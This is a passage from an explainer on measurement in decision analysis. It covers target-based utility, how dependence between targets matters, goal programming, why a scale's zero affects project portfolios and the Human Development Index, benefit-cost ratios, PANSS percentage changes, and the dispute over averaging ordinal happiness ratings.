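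A group that shares a target can average its members' probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who put the lowest acceptable profit between 8% and 12%, between 9% and 11%, and between 10% and 14%. If each considers every level in their range equally likely, their probabilities that a profit of 11% is acceptable are 0.75, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.67. Averaging interval-scale scores failed earlier because anyone could double the scores on one scale, but these numbers are all probabilities of the same event, so they can't be rescaled.

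### When the target depends on the outcome

The formula for P(X ≥ T) assumes that the target is independent of the outcome, so learning the outcome doesn't change the probability of any target. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target depends on inflation. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and the investor is choosing between two funds.

| | High inflation | Low inflation |
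|---|---|---|
| Target return | 7% | 3% |
| Fund A | 8% | 4% |
| Fund B | 4% | 8% |

Fund A always reaches the target, and Fund B reaches it half the time. But each fund pays 4% or 8% with equal probability, so any utility function that depends only on the return ranks them equally. The formula scores a 4% return at 0.5 and an 8% return at 1, so it gives both funds 0.75, when the correct values are 1 for Fund A and 0.5 for Fund B.

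Adding a percentage point to each of Fund B's returns would make them 5% or 9%, a better distribution than Fund A's 4% or 8%, but Fund B would still miss the target under high inflation. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) studies how comparing options by their distributions relates to comparing them by their chance of meeting a target, when outcomes and targets are dependent.

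Sometimes changing the scale removes the dependence. If inflation could be 5% or 1%, subtracting inflation from every figure makes the target 2% in both cases. Fund A then returns 3% either way, while Fund B returns −1% or 7%, so the investor can compare them against one target. Otherwise, the investor can work out the probability of success separately for high and low inflation and average the two.

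People may also raise their targets when they see a promising option. If the target moves only part of the way towards the option, this doesn't change whether the option meets it. Someone who wants 18 tonnes and is offered 30 might raise the target to 24, but 30 is still enough. An option that fell short of the original target would also fall short of the adjusted one.

### Several targets

*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (Bordley and Kirkwood, 2004) extends the approach to several criteria, each with its own target. In the paper, a decision maker is "target oriented" if utility depends only on which targets the outcome meets.

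Suppose two funds have offered the council grants for its bridge. A county fund will pay if the bridge opens by June, and a heritage fund will pay if a panel approves its appearance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a design meets each target, and p₁₂ the probability that it meets both. Meeting neither has a utility of 0 and meeting both has a utility of 1. Meeting only the first has a utility of k₁, and meeting only the second has a utility of k₂. The probability of meeting only the first target is p₁ − p₁₂, so expected utility is

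k₁(p₁ − p₁₂) + k₂(p₂ − p₁₂) + p₁₂

or, after rearranging,

k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)p₁₂

Yan, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis*, give this formula and its extension to any number of targets. If k₁ and k₂ add to 1, the last term disappears, leaving an additive model with weights k₁ and k₂. The council then gains the same utility from one grant whether or not it gets the other.

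If the council can't build without both grants, one grant alone is useless, so k₁ and k₂ are both 0 and expected utility is p₁₂, the probability of meeting both targets. If either grant would pay for the whole bridge and the second would add nothing, k₁ and k₂ are both 1 and expected utility is p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂, the probability of meeting at least one target. Bordley and Kirkwood compare such cases with the reliability of machines. The first case is like a chain, which holds only if every link does, and the second is like an aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines.

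Design A meets the June deadline with probability 0.9 and wins the panel's approval with probability 0.5. Design B has a probability of 0.7 for each. If meeting one target doesn't affect the chance of meeting the other, the probability of meeting both, p₁₂, is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for B.

| What the council needs | k₁ and k₂ | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grant is worth half as much as both | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
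| Both grants | 0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| At least one grant | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Each design meets 1.4 targets on average, so they tie if the council only counts grants. B is better if the council needs both, and A is better if one is enough.

Suppose k₁ and k₂ both equal k. B's expected utility then exceeds A's by 0.04(1 − 2k), so B is better if one grant is worth less than half as much as two, and A is better if it is worth more. From knowing that two grants are better than one, and one better than none, the council can conclude only that k is between 0 and 1. An analyst could find k with a standard gamble between both grants and none.

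With one target, ranking a hit above a miss was enough because there were only two levels. Two targets produce four combinations, and choosing between uncertain options requires cardinal utilities for those combinations. The council needs only to rank the levels within each criterion, such as earlier and later opening dates, but it still has to judge how much each combination of grants is worth. If it knew which grants each design would win, ranking the combinations would be enough.

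Targets can also combine in more complicated ways. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a buyer who considers a house worthwhile if the price is reasonable, or if both the location and the facilities are satisfactory. If the probabilities of meeting these targets are 0.4 for price, 0.7 for location and 0.6 for facilities, and the three are independent, the house is worthwhile with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.652. The second term covers the case in which the price is too high but the location and facilities are both satisfactory.

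Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler showed in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (2006) that some utility functions for several criteria have no equivalent set of targets. The two-target formula suggests why, since only its last term depends on both criteria together, and that term has the same sign at every level of performance. If extra width makes extra load capacity more valuable on a narrow bridge but less valuable on a wide one, no single pair of targets, one for width and one for capacity, can reproduce that change of sign.

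### Dependence and interaction

The comparison between designs A and B assumed that the two targets would be met independently, but a shortage of skilled builders could both delay the bridge and spoil its appearance. The table keeps each design's probability of meeting each target the same and changes only how often the design meets both.

| How the successes are related | A: both | B: both | A: at least one | B: at least one |
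|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide as rarely as possible | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Coincide as often as possible | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

When the council needs both grants, B's lead grows from 0.04 under independence to 0.20 in the last row. But if B's successes coincided as rarely as possible while A's were independent, A would lead 0.45 to 0.40.

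Tsetlin and Winkler (2007), in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, study dependence both between targets and between levels of performance. Their example is a new product whose targets are the best cost, quality and features that competitors offer. They show that dependence can matter a great deal, and establish when more of it helps and when it hurts. In the two-target formula, this is determined by the sign of 1 − k₁ − k₂. The decision maker wants the successes to coincide if k₁ and k₂ add up to less than 1, and wants one to be likely when the other doesn't occur if they add up to more than 1. In the additive case, where the sum is exactly 1, dependence makes no difference.

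The probability p₁₂ describes the world and is easy to confuse with k₁ and k₂, which describe what the decision maker wants. In *Multilinear target-based decision analysis with hybrid-information targets and performance levels*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) call additive preferences a strong assumption and illustrate interaction with a car whose powerful engine works against low fuel consumption. As described, this conflict is a fact about engines, and it could make meeting both targets less likely even if the buyer's preferences were additive. A better reason to reject the additive model would be that the buyer cares much less about fuel consumption once the car has a powerful engine.

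The number of utilities to assess grows quickly with the number of targets. With none met fixed at 0 and all met fixed at 1, two targets leave two utilities, five leave 30 and ten leave 1,022. Allowing only pairs of targets to interact reduces the 1,022 to 54, but it rules out some simple preferences. If the council needed three grants to build, having any one or two of them would be worth nothing. A model that used only single targets and pairs would then also assign all three together a value of zero.

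In *Robust multilinear target-based decision analysis considering high-dimensional interactions*, Feng, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a model that allows interactions among many targets but is easier to fit than the full model. They also check how strongly uncertainty about the targets and the model's parameters affects the recommendation. They test the method in simulations and in a comparison of smart thermometer patches.

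### What a cut-off leaves out

When performance is judged by a fixed target, all that counts is whether it meets the target. Suppose a council wants a bridge that can carry an 18-tonne fire engine. By that target, a bridge that holds 17 tonnes is no better than one that holds 5. That may be true for the fire engine, but not for a farmer with a 10-tonne tractor. The council could add a second target for tractors or treat the target as uncertain, so that extra capacity counts at more than one level. If the council cares about every extra tonne, a single cut-off misrepresents its preferences.

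A cut-off can also encourage extreme risks. Suppose someone has $60, wants $100 and can make any fair bet that doesn't risk debt. Fair bets keep the average final amount at $60, and the final amount can't be negative, so the probability of reaching $100 can't exceed 60%. Achieving 60% requires ending with either exactly $100 or nothing, because any money left after a miss, or beyond $100 after a success, would lower the chance of success. For investors who want only to maximise their chance of reaching a fixed sum, *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) similarly describes the best strategy as essentially "all-or-nothing".

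Whether extra risk helps depends on whether the average is above or below the target. Suppose a design's capacity follows a bell curve with an average 2 tonnes above the target. Cutting the standard deviation from 4 tonnes to 2 raises the probability of success from 69% to 84%. If the average is 2 tonnes below the target, the same cut lowers the probability from 31% to 16%, so an engineer judged only on meeting the target would prefer the less predictable design.

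Organisations create this problem when they give managers fixed targets. *Utility-Probability Duality* proposes giving each gamble its own target instead, set so that the probability of reaching it equals the gamble's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A manager who picks the gamble most likely to reach its target then picks the one with the highest expected utility. But someone has to know the organisation's utility function to set these targets, so the method still needs a cardinal scale.

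### Distance from a target

A decision maker who cares how badly an option misses can measure the distance. Goal programming, a family of methods for choosing between options with several criteria, does this. In the weighted version that Gaspars-Wieloch (2021), in *From Goal Programming for Continuous Multi-Criteria Optimization to the Target Decision Rule*, describes, the best option is the one with the smallest value of

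w₁|x₁ − t₁| + w₂|x₂ − t₂| + … + wₙ|xₙ − tₙ|

where t₁ is the target on the first criterion, |x₁ − t₁| is the distance from it in either direction, and w₁ is the criterion's weight.

These distances are meaningless if the criteria have only ordinal scales. Suppose the target is the top grade on every criterion and the weights are equal. The option with the smallest total distance is then the one with the highest total of grades. Relabelling the grades can change which option that is, as it did for the option with grades of 3 and 1 and its rival with two 2s. If the council only counts targets met, the first option meets one and the second meets none, whatever numbers it uses for the grades.

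Even with cardinal scales, the council has to make the units comparable. Suppose it wants its bridge to cost $400,000 and carry 30 tonnes. If it adds up the misses with equal weights and doesn't convert the units, missing the cost target by one dollar counts as much as missing the load target by one tonne.

| Bridge | Over the cost target | Short of the load target | Total in $ thousands and tonnes | Total in $ millions and kilograms |
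|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | $0 | 20 tonnes | 20 | 20,000 |
| Steel | $200,000 | 0 tonnes | 200 | 0.2 |
| Stone | $400,000 | 5 tonnes | 405 | 5,000.4 |

Timber is closest in one set of units, but steel is closest in the other. Gaspars-Wieloch solves this by dividing each distance by the criterion's range across the available options. The costs span $400,000 and the capacities span 20 tonnes, so timber misses by 1, steel by 0.5 and stone by 1.25. But as with local scales in the additive model, the council must then adjust the weights whenever the ranges change.

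In this example, goal programming is equivalent to the additive model. Both targets are at the best available level, so each rescaled miss is 1 minus the option's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The option with the smallest weighted total of misses therefore has the largest weighted total of scores. The methods can differ when an option can overshoot a target, because weighted goal programming counts the excess as a miss. In one scenario of Gaspars-Wieloch's investment example, the investor wants revenue of €160,000 and gets about €201,552, and the extra €41,552 counts against the portfolio. Gaspars-Wieloch suggests that an investor might want to penalize the excess if higher revenue meant a higher tax rate.

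Bordley and Kirkwood's approach includes common forms of goal programming as special cases. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the generalised version assigns a utility of −a(t − x) to a performance level x below the target t, and b − c(x − t) to levels at or above it. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, utility depends only on whether the target is met. If a is positive, a bigger miss is worse. Yan and colleagues object that this contradicts Bordley and Kirkwood's own definition of a target-oriented decision maker, who should have only two levels of utility for a single target. The generalised version may still describe someone's preferences well, but the analyst now needs a cardinal scale of performance and has to ask how much worse a bigger miss is.

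When only some criteria have cardinal scales, a decision maker can use distances on those without inventing them for the rest. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022) propose a way to do this in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*. They use "target" for any criterion with a score, whether or not it has a cut-off. They count one improvement as at least as big as another if it gains at least as much on every cardinal criterion and, on every ordinal criterion, starts no higher and ends no lower. The ordinal condition is the only way of comparing the size of improvements that a ranking alone supports. They then reject an option if another is at least as good under every utility function and every set of probabilities that fits the available information, and strictly better under some of them.

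In an invented example, they compare six algorithms on running time and performance, which have cardinal scales, and on how easy the results are to explain, which has an ordinal scale. They rank five possible scenarios by probability. If they reject an algorithm only when another dominates it on every criterion in every scenario, all six remain, while their method rejects three. Some of that gain may come from ranking the scenarios, so the example doesn't show how much the cardinal scales contribute on their own. To narrow the choice to one algorithm, they must also assume that every improvement, and every difference in size between improvements, exceeds a minimum amount of utility.

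## When does the zero of the scale matter?

The doctor could pick the best city without a fixed zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the highest score highest. The zero can matter when someone chooses several things at once.

Suppose a council has $400,000 for small projects. It can spend it all on a playground that scores 60, or build a footpath and a cycle path that cost $200,000 each and score 25 each. The playground wins by 60 to 50. If the council adds 20 points to every score, the two paths win by 90 to 80, because they get the extra points twice. Adding b to every score adds nb to the total for a set of n projects, so raising all the scores favours sets with more projects. The zero makes no difference if every possible set is the same size, as when a coach picks a team of eleven.

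### A medical research budget

*Measurement issues in the evaluation of projects in a project portfolio* (Morton, 2015) shows how a standard scoring method can cause this problem. In the paper's example, a medical research institute has £200,000 to spend and four possible projects to choose from. It scores the worst project on each criterion 0 and the best 1.

| Project | Cost | Lives saved | Scientific impact | Score for lives | Score for science |
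|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200,000 | 6,000 | Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | £100,000 | 4,000 | Good | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | £100,000 | 4,000 | Good | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | £100,000 | 3,000 | Neutral | 0 | 0 |

The institute can afford either Project 1 or two of the others. Let w be the weight on lives and 1 − w the weight on science. Project 1 gets a total of 1, while Projects 2 and 3 together get

(2/3)w + (1 − w) = 1 − w/3

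Project 1 therefore wins under any weights that give lives some importance. This is suspicious, because Projects 2 and 3 would save 8,000 lives and Project 1 only 6,000.

Someone then proposes Project 5, which would cost £100,000, save 1,000 lives and have a neutral scientific impact. The institute has no reason to fund it, since Project 4 would save more lives for the same money. But Project 5 would save the fewest lives of any project, so it now scores 0 for lives saved and the other scores change.

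| Project | Score for lives with four projects | Score for lives with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | – | 0 |

The science scores stay the same. Projects 2 and 3 now get

(6/5)w + (1 − w) = 1 + w/5

so they beat Project 1 under any weights that give lives some importance. Adjusting the weights for the wider range of lives saved can't prevent the reversal, since each result holds for all such weights.

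Each new score for lives is 0.6 times the old score plus 0.4. A larger weight on lives could make up for the multiplication by 0.6. But each funded project also gets the extra 0.4, so Projects 2 and 3 together get it twice.

Even before anyone proposed Project 5, the original scores wrongly implied that funding Project 4 was no better than leaving it unfunded, although it would save 3,000 lives. Project 4 scores 0 on both criteria, and an unfunded project also adds 0 to the total.

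### Why sums need a ratio scale

Morton proves that if we value a set of funded projects by adding up their scores, the only change to the scores that is sure to keep all possible sets in the same order is multiplying every score by the same positive number. A ratio scale allows only such changes, so the order stays the same. An interval scale also allows us to add a constant to every score, which can change the order.

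To see why, let f(v) be the new score of a project that used to score v.

1. Funding a project that scores 0 doesn't change the total. This must still be true after the change, so f(0) = 0.
2. Two projects that score u and v have the same total as one project that scores u + v. Their totals must stay equal, so f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v).
3. It follows that f(2) = 2f(1) and f(3) = 3f(1). Two scores of 1/2 add up to 1, so f(1/2) is half of f(1). The same reasoning covers every fraction, and the numbers in between must follow because higher scores have to stay higher. So f(v) = av, where a = f(1).

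The first step alone rules out adding a constant, because v' = av + b turns a score of 0 into b.

Moving the zero doesn't always change the decision, since one set of projects may be far enough ahead to stay first. It can change the decision because the institute adds the projects' scores. If the institute judged each set by its best project alone, it could relabel the scores in any way that kept their order, provided it relabelled all the projects in the same way.

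### Scoring what happens without a project

Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, had already pointed out the mistake and proposed fixing it by scoring what happens if a project is not done. In their example, a consulting firm has eight possible software projects, A to H, and 2,500 days of programmers' time. It scores the projects on financial contribution, risk and fit with its main business, with 0 for the worst level on each criterion. The set with the highest total is B, C, D, E and H.

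But a project the firm doesn't do also counts as 0. This implies that by not doing a project, the firm loses $13,750, takes on the highest level of risk and gets the poorest fit. Clemen and Smith think it makes more sense to assume that not doing a project contributes $0, carries no risk and adds nothing to fit. On the firm's scale, that is worth about 0.258.

Projects B, C and D belong in the best set with or without this correction, and they leave 900 days. The firm can use those days for A or for both E and H.

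| Choice | Days needed | Total score | Gain over not doing the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| E and H | 750 | 0.660 | 0.144 |

The total for E and H counts the 0.258 twice. After the firm subtracts it, A is clearly better. The firm would also have chosen A if it had converted risk and fit into dollars, because it would then naturally have valued an undone project at $0. The dollar values and the original scores rank the eight projects in the same order, but they lead the firm to choose different sets of projects.

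The consulting firm set its zero below the value of not doing a project, so it overrated every project, which favoured doing more of them. In Morton's example, the research institute set its zero at 3,000 lives saved, well above the value of not funding a project, so it underrated every project, which favoured funding fewer.

Clemen and Smith found the same assumption in many published applications. In one, hospitals scored proposals on a financial scale whose zero was a loss of $150,000, because one proposal would lose that much. Rejecting any proposal therefore counted as losing $150,000. Martins, López and colleagues (2017), in *An MCDM project portfolio web-based DSS for sustainable strategic decision making*, compared scales for 32 projects at a Brazilian electricity company. They selected 21 projects using interval-scale scores and 23 using the corrected ratio-scale scores. De Almeida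 and Vetschera (2012), in *A note on scale transformations in the PROMETHEE V method*, discuss a method that excludes every project with a negative score, even if adding it would improve the whole set. An earlier attempt to fix this introduced a bias towards large sets.

Clemen and Smith's remedy is to include every project on the list in the total. A funded project i contributes its score vᵢ, and an unfunded one contributes vᵢ°, the score for not doing it. If there are eight projects, adding b to every score adds 8b to the total whichever projects are funded, so the ranking of the possible sets stays the same. Equivalently, the firm can add up the improvements, vᵢ − vᵢ°, for the funded projects. The subtraction removes b, so an interval scale is enough. Morton proves that b can differ from project to project, as long as all the scores have the same multiplier.

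We can check this with the research institute's scores for lives. Suppose an unfunded project saves no lives and has a neutral scientific impact.

| | Scale with four projects | Scale with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Score for saving no lives | −1 | −1/5 |
| Gain from Project 1 | 2 | 6/5 |
| Gain from Projects 2 and 3 | 8/3 | 8/5 |

On both scales, Projects 2 and 3 gain 4/3 as much as Project 1, the same ratio as 8,000 lives to 6,000. They tie with Project 1 on science, so they beat it whether or not Project 5 is on the list.

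An ordinal scale is still not enough. In another of Morton's examples, a budget of £200,000 can pay for both projects X and Y or for project Z alone. Each project scores 1 if nobody does it.

| Project | Cost | Score if done | Score if done, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £100,000 | 3 | 27 |
| Y | £100,000 | 3 | 27 |
| Z | £200,000 | 4 | 64 |

Funding X and Y gives a total of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and funding Z gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. An ordinal scale allows cubing the scores because their order stays the same, but the totals become 27 + 27 + 1 = 55 and 1 + 1 + 64 = 66, so Z now has the higher total. The ranking reverses because cubing changes the sizes of the improvements. Compared with funding nothing, funding X and Y gains 4 points and funding Z gains 3 on the original scores, but the gains are 52 and 63 on the cubed scores.

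### Choosing a baseline

Clemen and Smith recommend giving each project its own score for the result of not doing it, because that result may differ between projects. If a project would prevent a loss, for example, not doing it should get a negative financial contribution.

Morton thinks this is sometimes unnatural. To score what happens without a diabetes project, the institute would have to estimate how many people would die of the disease. Such estimates are often contentious, and may be impossible to make accurately in countries with poor death records. They may also be irrelevant if every project is small compared with the number of patients. Morton would instead put the zero at "zero projects implemented", which means no lives saved. If value is proportional to lives saved, the first four projects score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Adding a project that saves 10,000 lives changes these scores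 to 3/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 3/10. All four scores shrink by the same factor, so the order of the sets can't change.

The two approaches agree in this example because "lives saved" already compares what happens with and without a project. Morton's approach is simpler when the data come in that form. When they don't, Clemen and Smith's approach has the advantage of requiring someone to ask what would happen without each project.

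Analysts can't assume that the worst project is worthless. *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection* (Liesiö and Punkka, 2014) presents ways to set the value of not doing a project when the decision maker can give only partial answers. With these methods, a project can be worth doing even if it has the worst level on every criterion.

### Multiplying scores

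An interval scale can still mislead a decision maker who multiplies scores instead of adding them, even if the alternative to each project is also scored. Morton imagines a research team that needs a mathematician and a programmer. It has one of each and can replace only one of them with someone better. The skills complement each other, so the team multiplies the two scores.

| Choice | Original scores | After adding 100 to each score |
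|---|---|---|
| Hire the new mathematician | 48 × 40 = 1,920 | 148 × 140 = 20,720 |
| Hire the new programmer | 30 × 60 = 1,800 | 130 × 160 = 20,800 |

The better hire is the mathematician on the original scale and the programmer on the new one. If we add b to two scores x and y, their product becomes

(x + b)(y + b) = xy + b(x + y) + b²

The sum x + y matters more as b increases. The sum is 48 + 40 = 88 with the new mathematician and 30 + 60 = 90 with the new programmer. The two choices tie at b = 60, and the programmer is the better choice when b is larger than that.

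Multiplying scores amounts to comparing percentage improvements. On the original scale, the new mathematician scores 60% higher than the present one (48 against 30), and the new programmer scores 50% higher (60 against 40). These percentages depend on where the zero is, like those for the doctor's cities, which is why Saaty and Vargas's rule of multiplying scores also needed ratio scales.

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index is the cube root of the product of a country's scores for health, education and income. The 2010 version of *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that percentage comparisons between countries depend on the bottom of each scale but not the top. It therefore sets the bottom at a subsistence level or a "natural" zero.

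The choice of zero can change which of two countries ranks higher. Suppose average life expectancy is 80 years in one country and 60 in another, the second country's education score is 40% higher, and their incomes are the same. The index sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years, so the first country's health score is 50% higher (60 years above the zero against 40) and it ranks first. If the zero were at 0 years, its health score would be only 33% higher and it would rank second.

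No schooling is a fairly clear zero for education, but the other zeros are harder to justify. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) justify a zero of 20 years for life expectancy on the grounds that no country in the 20th century had a lower figure. The 2010 note acknowledged lower figures during crises such as the Rwandan genocide. The zero for yearly income was $163 in 2010 and is $100 in the 2025 notes, which use a different year's prices.

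### Benefit-cost ratios

When a budget is limited, analysts often rank projects by benefit divided by cost and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Clemen and Smith describe this as an approximate way to find the best set of projects. The ranking also depends on where the zero is set. On the research institute's original scores for lives, Project 1 gains 0.5 points per £100,000 and Project 2 gains 0.33. After Project 5 is proposed, the figures are 0.5 and 0.6, so the order reverses. Clemen and Smith instead divide the gain over not doing the project, vᵢ − vᵢ°, by the cost. In their example, this moves Project A ahead of Project E.

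Measuring everything in money doesn't fully solve the problem, because analysts still have to decide what counts as a benefit and what counts as a cost. Suppose a bypass would bring benefits of £12 million, cost the government £4 million to build and cause £2 million of harm through carbon emissions. A tram line would bring benefits of £9 million, also cost the government £4 million and cause no emissions.

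| Measure | Bypass | Tram line |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, with emissions as a cost | 12/6 = 2 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Ratio, with emissions as a negative benefit | 10/4 = 2.5 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| Benefits minus costs | £6 million | £5 million |

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, warns of this ambiguity and also uses carbon emissions as its example. Moving an item between benefits and costs changes their ratio but not the difference between them. The guide also tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a threshold such as 2. *Benefit‐Cost Ratios*, a review for water engineers, recommends abandoning the ratio in serious economic evaluation.

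A ratio is still useful when public money is the constraint, if only public money goes in the denominator. HM Treasury calls this ratio the return on public sector cost. Analysts subtract all other costs from the benefits before dividing, so the bypass has a ratio of (12 − 2)/4 = 2.5 however they classify the emissions.

### Percentage improvements

Doctors often report a treatment's effect as a percentage reduction in a patient's symptoms. For schizophrenia, many use the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which has 30 items scored from 1 to 7, so a patient with no symptoms scores 30. *Is the PANSS used correctly?* (Obermeier, Schennach-Wolff and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers must subtract 30 from the scores before they calculate a percentage.

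Suppose one patient's score falls from 120 to 80 and another's falls from 60 to 42.

| Patient | Reduction in the raw score | Reduction after subtracting 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 80 | 40/120 ≈ 33% | 40/90 ≈ 44% |
| 60 to 42 | 18/60 = 30% | 18/30 = 60% |

The correction changes which patient improved by the larger percentage. It can also change the result of a trial, because many trials count a patient as responding to treatment only if the score falls by a set percentage, such as 50%. Without the correction, fewer patients appear to respond.

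Obermeier and colleagues searched ten leading psychiatric journals and found 39 articles that used percentage changes in PANSS scores. At least 24 of them, or 62%, had not subtracted the scale's minimum score of 30. Nine had, and the method in the other six was unclear. Only two articles explained the correction.

Subtracting 30 from PANSS scores gives the scale a sensible zero. Obermeier and colleagues say this turns it into a ratio scale, but a ratio scale must also have equal steps. If going from 7 to 6 on an item is a bigger improvement than going from 2 to 1, a 50% reduction in the corrected score may not mean that the patient's symptoms have halved.

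## How much harm does it do to treat ranks as amounts?

People often average ratings that may record only order, such as answers of "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" numbered 1 to 4. Choosing different numbers in the same order can change which of two groups has the higher average. But for some pairs of groups no choice of numbers can reverse the result, and for others only an implausible one can.

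Suppose the council asks residents of three districts to rate their new bridge.

| District | Poor (1) | Fair (2) | Good (3) | Excellent (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.9 |
| East | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 2.7 |
| South | 20% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 2.45 |

If "excellent" counts as 8 instead of 4, East's average rises to 3.1 and South's to 3.25, so South overtakes East. North stays ahead of both at 4.1, and would stay ahead under any other set of numbers that keeps the ranks in the same order.

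To see why, let v₁ to v₄ be the numbers for the four answers. Let S₂ be the share of residents who answered "fair" or better, S₃ the share who answered "good" or better, and S₄ the share who answered "excellent". A district's average is

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)S₄

because everyone contributes at least v₁, and each higher level adds its gap for the residents who reach it.

| District | Fair or better | Good or better | Excellent |
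|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| East | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| South | 80% | 45% | 20% |

North's share at or above each level is at least as high as the other districts', and higher for at least one level. Since every gap is positive, North's average is higher whatever the sizes of the gaps. East is ahead of South at the first two levels but behind at "excellent", so South's average is higher if the last gap is large enough. In general, one group's average is higher than another's under every increasing relabelling exactly when its share at or above each level is at least as high, and higher for at least one level. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) gives a version of this condition for regressions, which compare groups while holding other factors constant.

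The council could avoid the problem by comparing medians. The median resident answers "good" in East and "fair" in South, whatever numbers the council assigns to the answers. But the median is also "good" in North, so it can't show that North's ratings are better than East's.

### Comparing average gains

Comparing how much two groups have gained is harder. Suppose the council improves street lighting in two other districts, and residents rate their streets on the same four-level scale before and after.

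| District | Fair or better | Good or better | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| West, after | 85% | 35% | 10% |
| Centre, before | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Centre, after | 90% | 70% | 35% |

Both districts' averages rise under any numbering that keeps the answers in order, because the share of answers at or above each level never falls and rises for some levels. With the answers numbered 1 to 4, West gains 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 points and Centre gains 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. With the answers numbered 1, 2, 4 and 6, West gains 0.35 and Centre gains 0.50.

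West's gain is larger under every relabelling only if the share of its residents at or above each level rose by at least as much as Centre's. That is unlikely when two groups start from different places. West had many dissatisfied residents, so most of its gain came from people moving up from "poor". Centre had few, so its gain came higher up the scale. A ranking can show which of two improvements is larger only when one is at least as large as the other at every level, and neither of these improvements meets that condition.

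### The dispute over happiness scales

Happiness surveys usually offer a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

People who give the same answer to a question about happiness may not be equally happy. So with three possible answers, group A is certain to be happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share giving the highest answer in A is at least the share giving the middle answer in B. In a companion paper, published under the same title in 2018, Bond and Lang checked this condition for nine well-known research questions, including the effects of marriage, disability and unemployment, and found that the data never met it.

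Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group A then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A seems happier. But if the survey shows only order, we may replace each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where c is positive. The average for a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes

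exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

With c = 1, this is about 4.5 for A and 5.1 for B. The new scale stretches the top, and B has more very happy people because its happiness is more spread out. Bond and Lang show that some transformation of this kind reverses the order whenever the two groups' spreads differ. If the group with the lower average has the smaller spread, the transformation must stretch the bottom of the scale instead.

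They applied this to the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that people in a country don't become happier on average as the country gets richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose, assuming happiness followed a bell curve each year. The spread of happiness also fell, so stretching the bottom of the scale makes average happiness rise with income once c passes about 0.68. The rise is statistically significant at the 5% level only when c reaches 2.25, so it takes much more stretching to support the opposite conclusion than to undermine the original one.

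These calculations also assume that everyone uses the answers the same way, so that anyone who gives a higher answer is happier. Bond and Lang tested this assumption wherever the data allowed and rejected it every time. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) instead allows for people giving different answers when they feel the same.

In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* (2021), Kaiser and Vendrik replied that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests people don't. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

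Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how uneven the labels have to be to reverse a result. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring labels, divided by its largest possible value. Equal gaps give 0, and putting the whole range into one gap gives 1. The labels 1, 2, 4, 6 have an unevenness of 0.20. The council would need an unevenness above 0.41 to reverse the order of East and South, but anything above 0.07 can be enough to reverse the comparison of gains in West and Centre.

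To find out how much unevenness is realistic, researchers surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in 2026. Each person rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then moved sliders to show how far apart the numbers were in their mind. The average unevenness was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36% of people wanted equal gaps. Because these answers rely on introspection, the researchers also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. Comparing the two implied an unevenness of about 0.14.

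They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals.

| Labels allowed | Share of estimates whose sign can reverse |
|---|---|
| Unevenness up to the observed average (0.15 to 0.20) | About 25% |
| Any increasing labels | About 60% |

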